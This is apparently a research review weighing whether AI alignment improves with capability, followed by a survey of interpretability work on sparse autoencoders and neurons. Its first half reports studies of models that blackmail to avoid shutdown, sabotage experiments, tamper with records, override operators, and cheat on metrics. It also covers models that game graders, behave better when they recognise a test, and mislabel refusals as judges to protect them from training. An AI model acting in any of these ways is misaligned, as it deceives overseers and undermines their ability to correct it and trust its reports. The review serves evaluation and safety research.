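In the early RLHF experiments, people compared a model's answers or attacked the model by hand. Much of the evidence about newer models comes from automated auditing, which Rinehart describes: an auditor model probes a target model, and a third model scores the exchange. Each audit starts from a seed, a short description of a scenario. In one scenario, the target runs a shopping assistant on the dark web; in another, it faces shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor plays the user and simulates the results of any tools. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing the best alignment metric Anthropic has, though a very imperfect one.

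Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from Petri, the company's open-source auditing tool. Two auditor models each tested every target model on 181 scenarios, and three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. The newest models did better than their predecessors on most traits, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Earlier models much more often helped with making harmful drugs or planning terrorist attacks, or lied to users about what they had done. Scores on each trait run from 0 to 1 and depend on how many scenarios could elicit that trait, so they are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in a tenth of its real conversations.

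Anthropic's models improved quickly. The company released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, and Leike reports better audit results at each step. Its 2026 audits mostly continued the trend, apart from the slight dip with Mythos 5.1. Some other developers' models lagged behind. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than any other model in the Petri comparison, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

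### Three explanations

Leike gives most of the credit to targeted training. The models that worried him in early 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3, which lied a lot. Most such models would also blackmail people to avoid shutdown. Anthropic then made training material against agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent working against the people it serves. The material consisted of examples to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike writes that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0 and has been there ever since."

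He adds that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If so, capability alone can't explain why Claude behaves well.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso observes that developers keep adding reinforcement learning and the models keep getting better at following developers' intent. He thinks many apparent failures are honest misreadings of what people want. In one well-known test, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers trades on inside information and then covers it up. Garriga-Alonso argues that the managers had hinted that they wanted this. The rate of the behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He therefore expects greater capability to help, since a more capable model should be better at working out what people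 want.

But his "default" includes alignment research. He wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment". One of his examples of how easy the problem has become is itself an alignment method, in which researchers used a lie detector as a training signal and cut a model's lies from 25% to 5%. He later told Hubinger that Anthropic's good work was a large part of why alignment was on track, and that things would be terrible if everyone quit.

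In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak argues that alignment is improving as capability grows, but too slowly for the stakes. He lists dishonesty, reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) and vulnerability to hostile inputs as problems that developers haven't fully solved. He doesn't claim that capability raises alignment by itself, and his own research aims to make alignment improve faster as capability grows. He also thinks models have passed the point where human supervision could keep them safe, yet alignment has kept improving. He links this to models showing little scheming, which lets developers use them to monitor other models. On this account, greater capability helps alignment partly by giving developers better monitors, as long as the monitors are honest.

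All three positions leave a role for post-training, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. They disagree more about how much further research is needed to keep models aligned. Many readers take the phrase "by default" to mean something stronger, that more capable models would behave well even without targeted training, and the evidence can test that claim.

### The same model with and without the training

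Leike's example can't test that claim because Sonnet 4.5 differed from earlier models in many ways, and he doesn't report how a copy trained without the new data would have behaved. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides better evidence.

Researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a small open model and one alignment failure at a time to fix in it. Five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on benchmark data, and a method failed if it significantly lowered the model's scores on knowledge, maths or following instructions. Every method for a given failure started from the same model, so a better base model can't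 explain the gains.

For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall figure is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that does nothing on one of them scores zero however well it does on the others. These were the best results:

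| Failure | What the untrained model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its output | 60% |
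| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The best method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in Petri audits for almost every failure. So Leike's claim that simple interventions are very effective is well supported for some failures, but less so for sycophancy or concealed uncertainty. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters even in the transfer tests. However, separate week-long runs on models of 32 and 72 billion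 parameters also reduced all ten failures together.

The most relevant result for frontier models comes from an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Chen and colleagues had the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for this checkpoint. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best data set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

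This is good evidence against the strong version of "by default". The checkpoint was already highly capable, yet it still had a lot of misbehaviour that training could remove. The comparison understates the total effect of alignment training, because the checkpoint had already had some. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced its score, while Anthropic's training had to deal with many other problems. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning for skill.

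The same result supports Garriga-Alonso's more moderate view. Alignment training was necessary, but a small amount had a large effect. Sonnet 5's data set contained only about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than developers of open models have reported using for alignment. As with LIMA, most of the relevant knowledge must already have been in the model.

### What the human researchers added

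Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that improved safety without damaging capability.

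The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. A second experiment gives better evidence of how much credit the researchers' ideas deserve. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from those ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well.

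The agents relied heavily on earlier human research, and every run began with a survey of the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a recipe that researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the best sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. The experiment suggests that one more human idea added little once the agents had access to years of earlier ones. That matters to someone deciding whether to enter the field, but it doesn't measure what the field has contributed.

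### Greater capability with worse behaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI had a new model that was more capable but less aligned than its predecessor. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued working without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

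One regression doesn't refute a general trend, and OpenAI hasn't explained what in the training caused it. But this model will be missing from most comparisons across models, because they include only released ones. If developers hold back models that do badly on alignment tests, released models will seem to become better aligned as they become more capable, even if there is no such trend among all the models developers train. Part of the credit for the trend would then belong to the people who built the tests and held back the models that did badly on them.

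*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined what reinforcement learning for skill does without any safety training, using checkpoints from such a run of OpenAI's o3. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

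To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then worked on a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
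|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding tests, it also became more likely on average to side with the grader, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. This is direct evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning simply makes models better at following developers' intent. But it doesn't show that current alignment methods would have failed, because the run didn't include them.

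Larger models may also be easier to misalign. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile or deceptive on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and the resulting misalignment was 0.67.

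With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the result depends on the largest ones. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs. Size also isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.74 points on a ten-point alignment scale, about twice as much as its base model, which is the same size. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

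Scale may make models more responsive to training, whether the training is good or bad. Garriga-Alonso cites a FAR.AI study which found that larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak without safety training, but learned more efficiently from training against attacks. If this pattern is general, better base models make alignment work more productive and careless training more dangerous. Behaviour should then improve with capability at developers who do alignment work well, and perhaps get worse at those who don't.

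### Beyond the blackmail tests

Leike's "essentially 0" seems right for the failures that Anthropic trained against, such as blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) searched for new scenarios in which agents would still misbehave, and ran each one 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an AI company is about to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the agent running the experiment has already objected. In another, a founder who has secretly paid himself $35,000 asks an agent to tidy up the records before investors see them. The table shows how many times out of 20 runs each model misbehaved.

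| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered without permission but told the team | Tampered with company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

No Claude model committed covert sabotage, and most of them rarely tampered with records. This suggests that Anthropic's training did more than teach its models to pass the blackmail tests. But the Claude models often overrode their operators openly, so agentic misalignment in the broad sense was not close to zero. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and Lynch and colleagues tailored the scenarios to the models they were searching with, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often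 such failures happen in ordinary use.

Claude models did much worse in a third test, which asked them to judge another model's behaviour. In every transcript, the other model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When told instead that the label "compliant" would be used this way, their error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged the refusal and then explained that the correct label would have bad effects on training.

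Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, topics that Claude models tend to show concern about. Stricter instructions reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label. The errors still matter for automated auditing, which often uses Claude models as judges. An auditing team that also uses the scores for training should check whether its judge avoids reporting some behaviours in order to protect them.

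### When a model recognises the test

A model can also get a better score by noticing that it is in a test. Suppose it recognises a share $q$ of its tests, and misbehaves at a rate $m_{\text{test}}$ when it does and $m_{\text{real}}$ when it believes the situation is real. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

$$m = q\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{real}}$$

If a model misbehaves 2% of the time in tests it recognises and 20% of the time otherwise, recognising 10% of tests gives a measured rate of 18.2%. If its successor recognises 60% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by about half, to 9.2%, but users would see no improvement. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this effect could make greater capability appear to improve alignment. Alignment training could get undeserved credit in the same way if its examples resemble the tests.

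Leike reports that while Anthropic was developing Opus 4.5, the team found that one training data set was making the model much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If test awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, we'd expect the measured rate of misbehaviour to rise when awareness fell. Leike's best guess, based partly on examining the model's internal activity, is that test awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress on alignment. However, this wasn't a clean experiment, because the team also made many other changes to the model.

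Anthropic tested this more directly with Petri by rewriting the seeds to be more realistic and adding a classifier that made the auditor redo any implausible message before it reached the target. With both changes, Claude models said they were in a test less often, by a median of 47.3%. For most models, Anthropic found broadly similar rates of misbehaviour before and after the changes. In the invented example, a 47.3% drop in the share of recognised tests, from 60% to about 32%, would raise measured misbehaviour from 9.2% to about 14%.

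This is reassuring, but Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model said it suspected a test. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. That would lower measured misbehaviour and could hide an increase caused by models being less aware of the test. Claude models, which include one of the two best performers in the audit, mentioned being in a test more often than Gemini models did.

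Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight.

Reward-seeking creates a related problem that realistic tests may not solve. A model that seeks high scores from whatever is grading it could do very well on an alignment test, and Højmark and colleagues argue that such results can't distinguish it from a model that shares its developers' aims. The difference might appear only when nobody is grading, or when the grader is easy to fool. Audit scores are better evidence of how models behave under observation than of why they behave that way.

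### When capable models do the research

In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model acts as the teacher and trains a stronger one. The question is how close the strong model gets to the performance it would reach with correct answers to learn from. The metric is the performance gap recovered:

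$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's score, $c$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and $s$ is the strong model's score after training by the weak teacher. If $w$ is 60, $c$ is 80 and $s$ is 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing results, and reached 0.97. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The best method also scored 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

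Researchers at OpenAI, including Leike, had introduced both the problem and the metric in 2023. How much credit they deserve for the 0.97 depends on what the result is compared with. The agents account for up to 0.74 of it, because with the metric alone the score would have stayed at 0.23 or risen more slowly. But the entire result also depended on the metric, since without it the agents would have had no score to improve. The two credits add up to more than the total, as they did for the invented method and scale.

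The agenda deserves less credit if someone else would soon have posed a similar problem. Posing a good problem may be easier than inventing a good method, but it isn't trivial. Leike says that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve supervision on tasks whose results are hard to judge, and made little progress. Researchers don't yet have a score for such tasks that agents can reliably improve. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its experiment partly because success on that problem has a single objective measure. As agents make it easier to generate ideas, humans will probably contribute to alignment more by choosing problems and measuring success on them.

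That contribution includes making the measure hard to cheat. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it without using the teacher. Anthropic disqualified this entry and others like it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score.

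The credit also depends on whether a high PGR on small models improves supervision of large ones. The failure on Sonnet 4 is a bad sign, but Anthropic tried only one method on it and scored it in a simple way. If later methods transfer to large models, the people who posed the problem will deserve part of the credit for safer models. Otherwise, the PGR of 0.97 will mostly be an achievement on a benchmark.

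## Interpretability findings and the growth of models

Capable models now do a lot of the work in interpretability too. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

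The two figures come from different networks, and the researchers used different tools, assisting models and standards for calling a neuron understood, so the figures do not show that interpretability research improved 50-fold.

General progress in AI could have contributed in three ways. Larger models might have cleaner internal concepts, so that any method finds more to explain. Stronger assisting models might write and check better explanations of the same concepts. And cheaper computing lets researchers build larger analysis tools and train them on more text. Each possibility has its own test:

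| Possible source of a better result | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner concepts in larger models | The size of the network under study, with a random-weight copy at each size | The analysis tool, the explaining model and the scoring standard |
| Stronger assisting models | The model that writes or checks the explanations | The network, the tool and the passages |
| Larger analysis tools | The size of the tool and the amount of text used to train it | The network and the explaining model |

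With all of these held fixed, the method's own contribution is whatever it adds over a simpler method.

### From activations to features

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Most layers contain a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose units are the neurons in this dispute. The numbers the network computes for a token are called activations.

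Many neurons responded to unrelated things, although neurons had seemed the natural place to look for concepts. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. These patterns can overlap without much confusion if only a few concepts are active at once.

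A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the patterns. It works like this:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. An encoder gives every feature in a large dictionary a score for how strongly it is present in an activation. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers.
3. The autoencoder keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
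4. A decoder adds up the remaining features, weighted by their scores, to rebuild the original activation.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the rebuilt activation more accurate.

In the common TopK version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to the activations of a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, the equations are:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{error} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

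Here $x$ is the activation, $z$ the list of feature scores, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt activation and $b$ a learned offset. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary.

Suppose there are only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary and the offset is zero, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. Keeping only the highest score gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one active feature perfectly reconstructs the activations of both neurons.

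Real dictionaries are much larger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 features for every number in the activation, or 262,144 features for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Only 32 of them can be active at a time.

Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing its input accurately from few features, which doesn't guarantee that a feature means anything. Interpreting a feature requires reading the passages that activate it and working out what they have in common. There are too many features for people to do this, so researchers mostly use language models.

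### Scaling up from a small model

Neuroscientists used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex represents images. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic applied it to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored how well each neuron could be explained, on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

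In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding features for millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* recounts that features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, and that related features lay close together. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was near other features for San Francisco. This was good evidence that the engineering needed to find features in a model of that size was feasible. It doesn't show how much the larger model helped, because the dictionary of features and the computing budget grew along with the model.

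Another group released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper on dictionary learning, although an Anthropic information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, says the company's team "pioneered" the technique. Without Anthropic, the basic technique would have arrived at about the same time, so the company deserves credit mainly for scaling it up. The other group used OpenAI's models, with credits donated by OpenAI, to write explanations of the features, so a capable model was already part of the method.

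### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

OpenAI had introduced this kind of automated explanation earlier in 2023. A language model reads passages that show how active a neuron was on each token, and writes a short explanation. A second model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI found that average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, though GPT-4's explanations still scored below those written by people. The neurons under study didn't change, so this gain came from the model that wrote the explanations.

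The gain was also limited, since around 98% of neurons still fell short of OpenAI's most generous standard. The neurons may really have responded to a mix of unrelated things, or one short explanation based on a handful of passages may have been a poor way to describe them. The scores alone can't show which is true, and most of the field assumed the first for three years.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

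Researchers went on to use similar scores to judge autoencoders. Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score shows that a feature reflects something the network has learned. They trained autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model
- copies with random weights, with or without the original embeddings (the numbers that first represent each token)
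- the model as it was before any training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the trained network scored clearly higher than the random one, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier comparison in its one-layer model.

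Scores rose with model size in the random networks as well as the trained ones. The random networks had no learned concepts, so higher scores in the trained networks alone would not show that larger models have cleaner concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific as the dictionary grows, and in their experiment the dictionary grew with the model. If so, this part of the trend is due to the larger dictionary used to analyze the model.

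They also explain how a random network could yield readable features at all. Suppose an activation is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where $D$ is a dictionary and only a few entries of $z$ are active. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is the same sparse mixture with a different dictionary. Text already has a sparse structure, since any particular word is absent from most passages, and a random layer can pass that structure on. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments these kept the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

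The networks did differ on one measure, the range of tokens a feature responded to. In random networks, a feature tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as we'd expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. We can credit the autoencoder with finding this difference, which is a property of the trained model. A high explanation score alone may reflect only the text and the assisting model's skill at spotting repeated words. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture a lot from trained models that the usual scores miss.

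### Comparison with simple probes

Researchers can read a network's activations with much less compute by using a linear probe, which needs no dictionary. They collect activations for labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit one weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification datasets. They chose conditions in which the autoencoder's ready-made concepts ought to help: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average, the autoencoder probes did worse in every condition.

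Because an average could hide a tool that is occasionally very useful, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods improved the best available result. They found no consistent improvement. This is the right test for counterfactual impact because it compares the probes with what researchers would have used anyway. Both kinds of probe use the same information from the trained model, and on these tasks the autoencoder did not reliably add to it.

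Autoencoders had also seemed helpful for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared. The post adds that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but that this may be a poor guide to usefulness. A larger dictionary can therefore score better on the standard measures without being more useful.

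Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task closer to safety. One of its two main goals had been to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders' features helped to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from those used in training. Linear probes did better and took little compute. The team then gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority, citing this result and parallel work.

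These two studies indicate that detection succeeded mostly because the trained model already represented harmful intent clearly enough for a weighted sum to identify it. They are less informative about discovery, because a probe can only detect what a researcher has thought to label.

### Finding hidden behaviour without knowing what it is

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested discovery directly. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering users. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

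An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The chat-only condition was a black-box control because it used nothing from inside the network. Each condition had 16 runs per model.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Hidden behaviour found |
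|---|---|
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the network's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling forces the target model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any conversation. All three can get around training that applies only when the model speaks as an assistant.

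The helper model improved text completion by about 23 points, with the same target models and basic technique. Most of that gain came from the assistance, but not necessarily from the helper's intelligence, because the helper also ran many varied inputs at once. Running a fixed list of the same number of prompts would show how much of the gain came from quantity alone.

Results also depended heavily on the target model. Text completion with a helper found over 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents. The gains were modest in models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A tool's success on AuditBench may therefore depend on how researchers planted the behaviour, and naturally occurring misalignment could be harder to find.

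Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of target. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one exception in a blog post. In one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the chat-only investigator never found the behaviour. The autoencoder's most active features included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", and the investigator that used them correctly guessed that the model had unusual views on regulation. The method deserves credit here because nobody had to label anything first.

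But an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another network's activations, also worked on this behaviour. On another version of the same model, the oracle raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. The autoencoder's contribution looks smaller compared with this next-best method.

A useful tool may also seem ineffective because the investigator using it is weak. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed good evidence when tested on their own, yet didn't help the agent. It might use a tool only five to ten times before going back to chat, and it struggled to pick the relevant features from a long list. Haiku's limitations could therefore partly explain the autoencoder's poor result. Repeating the experiment with a stronger investigator, but the same targets and tools, would show how much they contributed.

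### Returning to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do, so researchers can trace circuits without training a dictionary first. Dictionary learning began from the belief that neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable, which several researchers now think was largely wrong.

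Cammarata makes the broadest case. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix jobs have expanded from one job into a related one. For example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still be included.

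Cammarata ran the cleanest test so far of whether a model's size determines how interpretable it is. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

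The architectural changes, not size, made neurons readable in this network. Other researchers had designed those changes to help deep networks learn better, and clearer neurons were a side effect. General progress therefore contributed to interpretability here, but in a way that a comparison of model sizes would miss. However, an image network is only an indirect guide to language models, and Cammarata judged what was readable.

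*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, provides more detailed measurements for language models. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

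Random text is an easy comparison, so a description that only said "mentions Colorado" might do very well, much as explanations of single-token features did in random networks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes the harder standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would, and suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt.

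Tigges and colleagues tested more than recognition. Their agents' descriptions let a model simulate a neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are harder to dismiss as clever labelling, but they depended on capable agents as well as readable neurons. They also apply mainly to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

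All the sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% error limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

The number of important neurons per token still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Important neurons therefore make up a smaller share of a larger model, but there are more of them to explain. The share is the better measure of how concentrated activity is, but the number matters more to someone planning to check every important neuron. Neither figure shows whether a neuron's concept is clean, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

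The post also points out that Goodfire's test left out one expert that handles every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

### A different question about each neuron

Anthropic's November 2026 research suggests that part of the change since 2023 came from asking a better question. Earlier automated explanations described the inputs that activated a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what the neuron then adds to the model's output.

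One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", though its inputs alone look like a random mixture. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

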